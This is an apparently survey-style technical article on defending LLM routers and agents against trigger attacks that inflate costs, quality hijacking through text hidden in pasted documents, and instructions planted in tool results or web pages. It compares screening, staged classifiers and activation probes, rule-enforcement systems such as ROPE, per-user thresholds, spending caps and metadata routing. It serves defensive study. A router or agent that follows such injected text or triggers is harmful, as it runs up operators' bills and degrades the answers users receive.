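They recommend basing routing decisions on information that the application controls, such as the type of task or the customer's subscription, and not on the user's text alone. For example, a writing assistant could send every request from its spell-check button to the weak model, so a trigger in the text would have no effect. This doesn't work for an open chat box, where the user's text may be the only indication of how hard the task is.

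## Checking only some queries and limiting users instead

Screening and paraphrasing defenses process every query, although most queries are honest and many would go to the weak model anyway. An operator can save money by checking only the queries that might cost extra. It can also limit each user's spending, which needs no model call.

### Checking only the queries routed to the strong model

A trigger raises the bill only if the query reaches the strong model. The operator can therefore run the router first, send everything below the threshold straight to the weak model, and check only the rest. In ordinary traffic, this cuts the defence's expected cost from d to p·d per query. When some queries carry triggers, the cost is slightly higher,

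d·[p + a·u·(1 − p)],

because the upgraded queries need checking too. If 1% of queries carry a trigger with the usual 87% upgrade rate, the operator checks 50.4% of traffic when p is 50%, and 10.8% when p is 10%. The defence recovers as much money as before.

The table shows the attack share at which a perfect check breaks even for the earlier 600-token query, with GPT-6.2 Astra as the strong model and Sol as the weak one.

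| Screening model | p = 50%, every query | p = 50%, strong-bound only | p = 10%, every query | p = 10%, strong-bound only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 1.1% | 0.56% | 0.61% | 0.06% |
| Sol | 22% | 12% | 12% | 1.4% |
| Astra | 88% | 72% | 49% | 8.0% |

When p is 10%, even Sol becomes a plausible judge. The upgrade rate may also be lower at that p, because a trigger has to raise the score further to cross the threshold. But on OpenRouter, nine triggers moved every query even though p was only 4%.

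Attacks also make up a larger share of the queries the operator checks. If p is 10% and 1% of all queries contain triggers, about 8% of the queries bound for the strong model contain one. If a detector caught all of these and wrongly flagged 4% of honest queries, about 69% of its flags would be correct, compared with 20% if it checked every query.

Checking only some queries doesn't help honest users with hard questions. They face as many false alarms as before, and they are now the only ones who wait for the check. They may also wait longer, because a check that depends on the router's decision can't start until the router has decided.

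The same approach works for paraphrasing. The operator can have Luna write the short version for the router only when a query scores above the threshold, and then route by the second score. With a p of 10%, this costs $12 per million queries instead of $120. But an honest query near the threshold has to score above it twice to reach the strong model, so some hard questions will go to the weak model unless the operator recalibrates.

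This method misses attacks that push queries to the weak model. Zhang and colleagues tested such attacks on the RouteLLM routers and call them quality hijacking. Users have no reason to attack their own queries, but somebody else could hide the attack text in a document that a user pastes in. The query would go unchecked and the operator's bill would go down, so the only sign would be a worse answer. Checking a random 5% of the queries bound for the weak model would raise the checked share of traffic from 10% to 14.5%. That could reveal a large campaign, but it would protect few of the users targeted.

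### Staged screening

Staged screening runs a cheap check on everything and calls an expensive one only when the cheap check finds something suspicious. If the two checks cost d₁ and d₂, and the first passes a share e of traffic to the second, the average cost is

d₁ + e·d₂.

This costs less than running the second check on every query whenever e is below 1 − d₁/d₂. The first check can raise many false alarms, because a flagged query goes to the second check instead of being refused. But an attacker has to fool only the cheaper first check, because queries that pass it never reach the second.

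The best-documented example protects Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks, not routers against triggers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier screened the user's prompt and another screened the answer. This version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

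*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares that design with three later ones. The table shows how much computing each used relative to the older design, and the share of real traffic each refused.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
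| Two stages, both language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the first two-stage design, a small model checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, which costs about three times as much to run. By the formula above, this design costs 43% as much as using Haiku on everything, and the small model accounts for 77% of the total, which matches the share in the paper. The design cut costs by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single classifier, but a factor of 3 came from updating the second-stage model and only a factor of roughly 2 from staging.

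The larger saving came from replacing the small model with a linear probe. As Claude processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and the probe calculates a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the conversation is harmful. Because the activations already exist, the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many. The probe passes 5.5% of traffic to Haiku, and the final score combines both results.

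Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% overhead for this last design on Claude Opus 4 traffic, and a refusal rate of 0.05%, an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Most of that drop did not come from staging. In the newer comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the design with the probe refused somewhat more than the two-stage design without it. The researchers had tuned the classifiers in the first three designs to refuse about 0.1% of a public set of conversations, so their refusal rates were bound to be similar.

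### Probes on Gemini

Google DeepMind reached a similar design for Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their system relies on the probe when its score is very low or very high, and sends only the prompts with scores in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone also did better than Flash.

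The weights reflect how rare attacks are. A false alarm counted ten times as much as a missed attack if the prompt was ordinary, but less than half as much if it was a harmless question about cybersecurity. The table shows how often several classifiers flagged harmless prompts when used alone.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts | Very long prompts | Harmless cybersecurity questions |
|---|---|---|---|
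| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Another probe design | 1.1% | 82% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 26% |

Both probes were trained only on short prompts, but one worked on long prompts while the other flagged most of them. Training another probe on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. An operator whose users paste in documents would have to test a probe on long prompts before relying on it.

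The last column shows a problem similar to the one routers have with hard queries. A harmless question about a security flaw looks like an attack, and the chosen probe flagged such questions about ten times as often as ordinary prompts. RerouteGuard also made more mistakes on hard questions that were not attacks.

### Staging a check for triggers

Probes are harder to use with a router than with a single model. A jailbreak probe uses the activations of the model that is about to answer, but a router's operator wants to stop the query before the strong model processes it. An operator that hosts Astra-like models could process the query on the strong model, run the probe, and switch models before any output. At the example prices, processing 600 tokens on Astra costs 0.48 cents and starting again on Sol costs 0.52 cents. The total, 1.00 cents, is about half the 2.08 cents it costs to have Astra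 answer. An operator who rents models through an API has no access to their activations. If the router is itself a language model, a probe could use the router's activations instead, but nobody seems to have trained a probe to find triggers.

A small detector such as RerouteGuard could serve as the first stage instead. It costs $7.50 per million queries and wrongly flags only 2.5% of honest ones, so having Sol judge the flagged queries would add about $38 per million. If both stages catch every attack, the combination breaks even when 0.85% of queries carry a trigger, compared with 22% when Sol alone screens every query. With Astra as the second judge, the combination breaks even at 17%.

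The second judge also protects honest users. If it clears nine out of ten of the honest queries that the detector flags, the false-positive rate falls from 2.5% to 0.25%, and the users it clears lose only a second or two. The nine-out-of-ten figure is an illustration, and the real share may be lower because a larger model may mistake many of the same queries for attacks as the small detector does.

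### Limiting the harm a cheap model can do

A cheap model makes more mistakes, but an operator can limit which kinds of mistake have an effect. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) do this for agents that send emails, make payments and edit files. An attacker may hide instructions in something these agents read.

ROPE gives every sensitive detail of an action a default rule about where its value may come from. For example, the recipient of a payment might have to appear in the user's request. Before each task, a language model reads the request and may change some rules to suit it. This model never reads the emails or web pages that could contain an attack. An ordinary program then enforces the rules, with no further model calls.

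The rule-setting model can make a rule too strict, which blocks legitimate work, or too loose, which lets an attack through. Ma and colleagues therefore tested a "clamp" that discards any change that would loosen a default rule. The table shows how four models set the rules for 60 tasks and how often attacks then succeeded.

| Rule-setting model | Rules loosened | Rules tightened | Attack success | Attack success with clamp |
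|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 16 | 0.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67 | 16 | 5.8% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17 | 9 | 1.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16 | 13 | 1.6% | 0% |

The clamp removed the security risk of using a cheaper model, but users got less done. When no attack was present, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with Opus setting the rules and no clamp, but only 15.0% to 18.3% with the three cheaper models and the clamp. With the default rules alone, it completed 25.0%, and those rules also stopped every attack. A clamped model can only add restrictions to the defaults, so it makes sense that the agent completed fewer tasks with one. An operator with only a cheap model would have done better to use the default rules alone.

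A router's operator could apply the same idea by letting a cheap check move queries only from the strong model to the weak one. An attacker who fooled the check would get only the model the router had already chosen, and the check's mistakes could never raise the bill. Those mistakes would all fall on honest users with hard queries, as they did with ROPE, so the operator should confirm that the check stops enough attacks to be better than no check.

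### A separate threshold for each user

The remaining limits need no extra model call. Shafran and colleagues suggest looking for users whose queries go to the strong model unusually often and giving them a stricter routing threshold. The operator could adjust each user's threshold over time to keep the share of their queries reaching the strong model about constant. If a user added a trigger to every query, all of their scores would rise, but so would their threshold, and the trigger would stop working.

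The same researchers point out that the router makes inaccurate decisions about new users until it has enough data on them, and that an attacker can keep opening new accounts, even one for every query.

Even a lot of data may not distinguish attackers from honest users. Suppose the router sends half of ordinary traffic to the strong model, and the operator restricts anyone whose first ten queries all go there. This rule would restrict about one in a thousand typical users and about half of attackers using a trigger with an 87% upgrade rate. But it would also restrict 35% of honest researchers whose questions are hard 90% of the time. Even after 100 queries, the counts would be close, with about 94 of an attacker's queries and 90 of a researcher's sent to the strong model.

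If the operator then holds the researcher to a 50% share, 40 of every 100 queries move to the weak model. At the earlier illustrative accuracies of 95% for Astra and 85% for Sol, that adds four wrong answers per 100 queries, and probably more, since the gap between the models tends to be larger on hard questions. Holding everyone to the same share also wastes money on users with easy questions, because half of those questions would go to the strong model. The operator can avoid that waste by using the share only as an upper limit.

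New accounts are less of a problem for arbitrage than for sabotage. If the operator needs ten queries to spot an attacker, each new account the attacker opens costs the operator about 7 cents in extra model use. Few people would spend a minute opening an account to gain that much, especially if it required a phone number or a payment card, but a saboteur who opens accounts automatically might not be deterred. The operator could start every new account on a strict threshold, but then an honest newcomer with a hard first question would get the weak model's answer.

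Attackers can get around limits on users by changing identity. *Chatter Attack* (2026) describes a related attack that consumes computing resources in a simulated language model service. The attack raised the paper's measure of resource use from 2.2 to 17.4. Blocking the attacker's IP address lowered it to 7.4, but when the attacker switched addresses it rose to 19.3, slightly above the level with no defence.

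A gentler option is to use the per-user share only to decide whose queries to check. If unusual accounts send 5% of traffic, screening just their queries with Sol costs $75 per million queries overall, the same as screening every query with Luna. The honest researcher would wait a little longer but still get the strong model's answer, unless Sol also made a mistake.

### Caps on spending and request rates

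A cap limits the loss even if the operator can't recognise the attack. If each account gets 20 strong-model answers a day and weak-model answers after that, a trigger can cost the operator at most 31 cents per account per day with Astra and Sol. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) argues that attacks on reasoning models call for enforced budgets rather than detection, because the answers still look normal and several of the attacks evade detectors.

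A cap does little unless it is close to normal use. According to the survey, when an attack runs to the output limit, the increase in cost depends mainly on how far the limit exceeds the length of a normal answer. If normal answers are 400 tokens, a 4,000-token limit lets an attacker multiply the output cost by ten. One group examined 1,455 public translation models and found that 1,370 had limits of 500 to 600 tokens, far above their typical output.

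But tight caps stop legitimate work. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks in which a compromised tool returns padded text that an agent keeps in its history, so the operator pays for it again at every later step. Attacked sessions cost up to $3.40, while the most expensive harmless session in that part of the study cost $0.025. A cap of $0.10, four times that harmless maximum, still interrupted nine of 24 longer legitimate tasks. Each of the nine had already passed nine of its ten milestones, so the operator had paid for nearly all of the work and the user had no finished result.

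They also tried releasing the budget in steps. The agent started with $0.10 and could receive up to $0.16 as a program outside the model confirmed its progress. This schedule interrupted no tasks, and the agent completed 22 of the 24, compared with 13 under the fixed cap. The researchers caution that the comparison does not isolate the benefit of checking progress, because the stepped budget also had a higher ceiling. A fixed cap of $0.16 might have worked just as well. Checking progress is harder in an open chat, where no program can tell whether an answer has brought the user closer to a goal.

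Rate limits restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time, but they do little against a trigger, which needs only one request to get an expensive answer. In the *Chatter Attack* test, per-user rate limits reduced resource use only from 17.4 to 16.4, while a limit on output length reduced it to 6.2.

When customers share capacity, a badly chosen rate limit can let one customer's traffic harm another. In a test reported in *Cooldown Landmines* (2026), each customer could send 15 requests a minute, but the main group of servers accepted only 12 in total. After one customer sent 14, the gateway rerouted another customer's only request from the United States to Europe. Elbakoury and colleagues warn that a provider's quota on one model can likewise force traffic onto a more expensive one. If a router switches to the strong model whenever the weak one is full, someone could raise the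 bill by flooding the weak model with easy questions. Individual limits low enough to fit within the shared capacity prevent this, but they slow down honest heavy users even when the servers are idle.

### Charging for the model that answers

An operator can remove the motive for arbitrage by charging users the full cost of every strong-model answer, which leaves no price difference to exploit. Users can still add triggers, but they pay for the resulting answers, as does a saboteur with a paid account.

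This approach moves the cost of hard questions and routing errors from the operator to the user. At the example prices, a user whose questions are hard 90% of the time would pay an average of 1.92 cents per query, 48% more than a typical user's 1.30 cents. That may be fair, since their answers cost more to produce. It is harder to justify charging 2.08 cents instead of 0.52 when the router mistakes an easy question for a hard one. The operator also has less reason to fix these mistakes once it no longer pays for them.

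Innocent users could also pay for somebody else's attack. A trigger hidden in a document would make anyone who pastes it in pay for the strong model, and an OverThink puzzle on a web page would raise the bill of everyone whose question leads there. The application could ask for confirmation before using the strong model, but at the earlier price for delay, a ten-second confirmation would cost the user about 4.3 cents, more than the 1.56 cents it could save. Confirmation makes more sense for an agent task that costs $5.00 on Astra and $1.25 on Sol.

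Itemised bills would also reveal which model answered each query, which is information the attack by Tang and colleagues requires. This matters little if every user pays full cost, but it could help attackers if some accounts are still free or flat-priced. Operators can't use this approach for free plans, so those plans still need a cap or a fixed choice of model.

### Routing on trusted metadata

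Triggers cannot influence a router that uses only information the application controls, but that router also has less information about each query. Elbakoury and colleagues note that a query's topic does not show whether it is a routine lookup or a complicated dispute. If a shop's help page sends every billing question to the weak model, a customer with a complicated dispute gets a poor answer.

The average may hide this. In an example from the same paper, a cheap model answers 99% of questions correctly but fails on the other 1%, which are all about one kind of drug interaction. The paper recommends that operators require the strong model for every question in a category where it is essential, instead of relying on an estimate of difficulty.

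That requirement has to come from metadata as well. If the application sends any text that mentions a medical problem to the strong model, a user can reach that model just by mentioning one. A separate page for medical questions only partly solves this, since anyone can type a different question there, but the operator can cap its use.

Simpler rules also save less money. In a hypothetical workload of 2 million queries a month from Elbakoury and colleagues, using only the strongest model costs $30,000. Fixed rules cut that to $8,220, and a trained classifier cuts it to $2,772. Switching from the classifier to fixed rules would give up a fifth of the saving. If triggers upgrade 87% of the queries that carry them, protection from triggers would be worth that much only if about 23% of queries carried one. The traffic shares are assumptions, and the paper's fixed rules may use the text as well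 as metadata, so an actual application could do better or worse.

As a compromise, the operator can use metadata, such as the type of account, to limit use of the strong model, and let the router choose based on the query's text within those limits. A free chat account might get the strong model a few times a day, while a paid research tool might let the router choose freely. Triggers would then work only where the operator had already decided it could afford the strong model.

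### Setting reasoning effort from the question alone

An application that retrieves web pages or documents can set the model's reasoning effort before reading them, based only on the user's question. A puzzle hidden in a retrieved page then can't raise the effort level. ROPE follows the same principle by keeping all outside text from the model that sets its rules.

The setting does not stop the model from working on the puzzle once it reads the page, so the application also needs a limit on reasoning tokens. On Astra, a limit of 1,000 tokens would hold the cost of reasoning to 4 cents, compared with 12 cents for a puzzle that adds 3,000 tokens. But GPT-5 used about 1,000 tokens on an ordinary murder mystery in the OverThink tests, so a limit that low would also cut short the answers to many legitimate hard questions. It might also cut short the answer to a question targeted by the attack,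 if the model uses all its reasoning tokens on the puzzle.

The question alone can also be a poor guide to how much thought is needed. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example "Is this contract valid?", which is four words long but may require legal expertise and a lot of context. A user who attaches a 40-page contract could get a hasty answer because the question looked simple. The application can offer a button that repeats the question with more effort, so that the user makes the decision instead of the system basing it on the document. The button helps users who notice that the first answer was superficial, but someone who trusts a wrong answer has no reason to press it.
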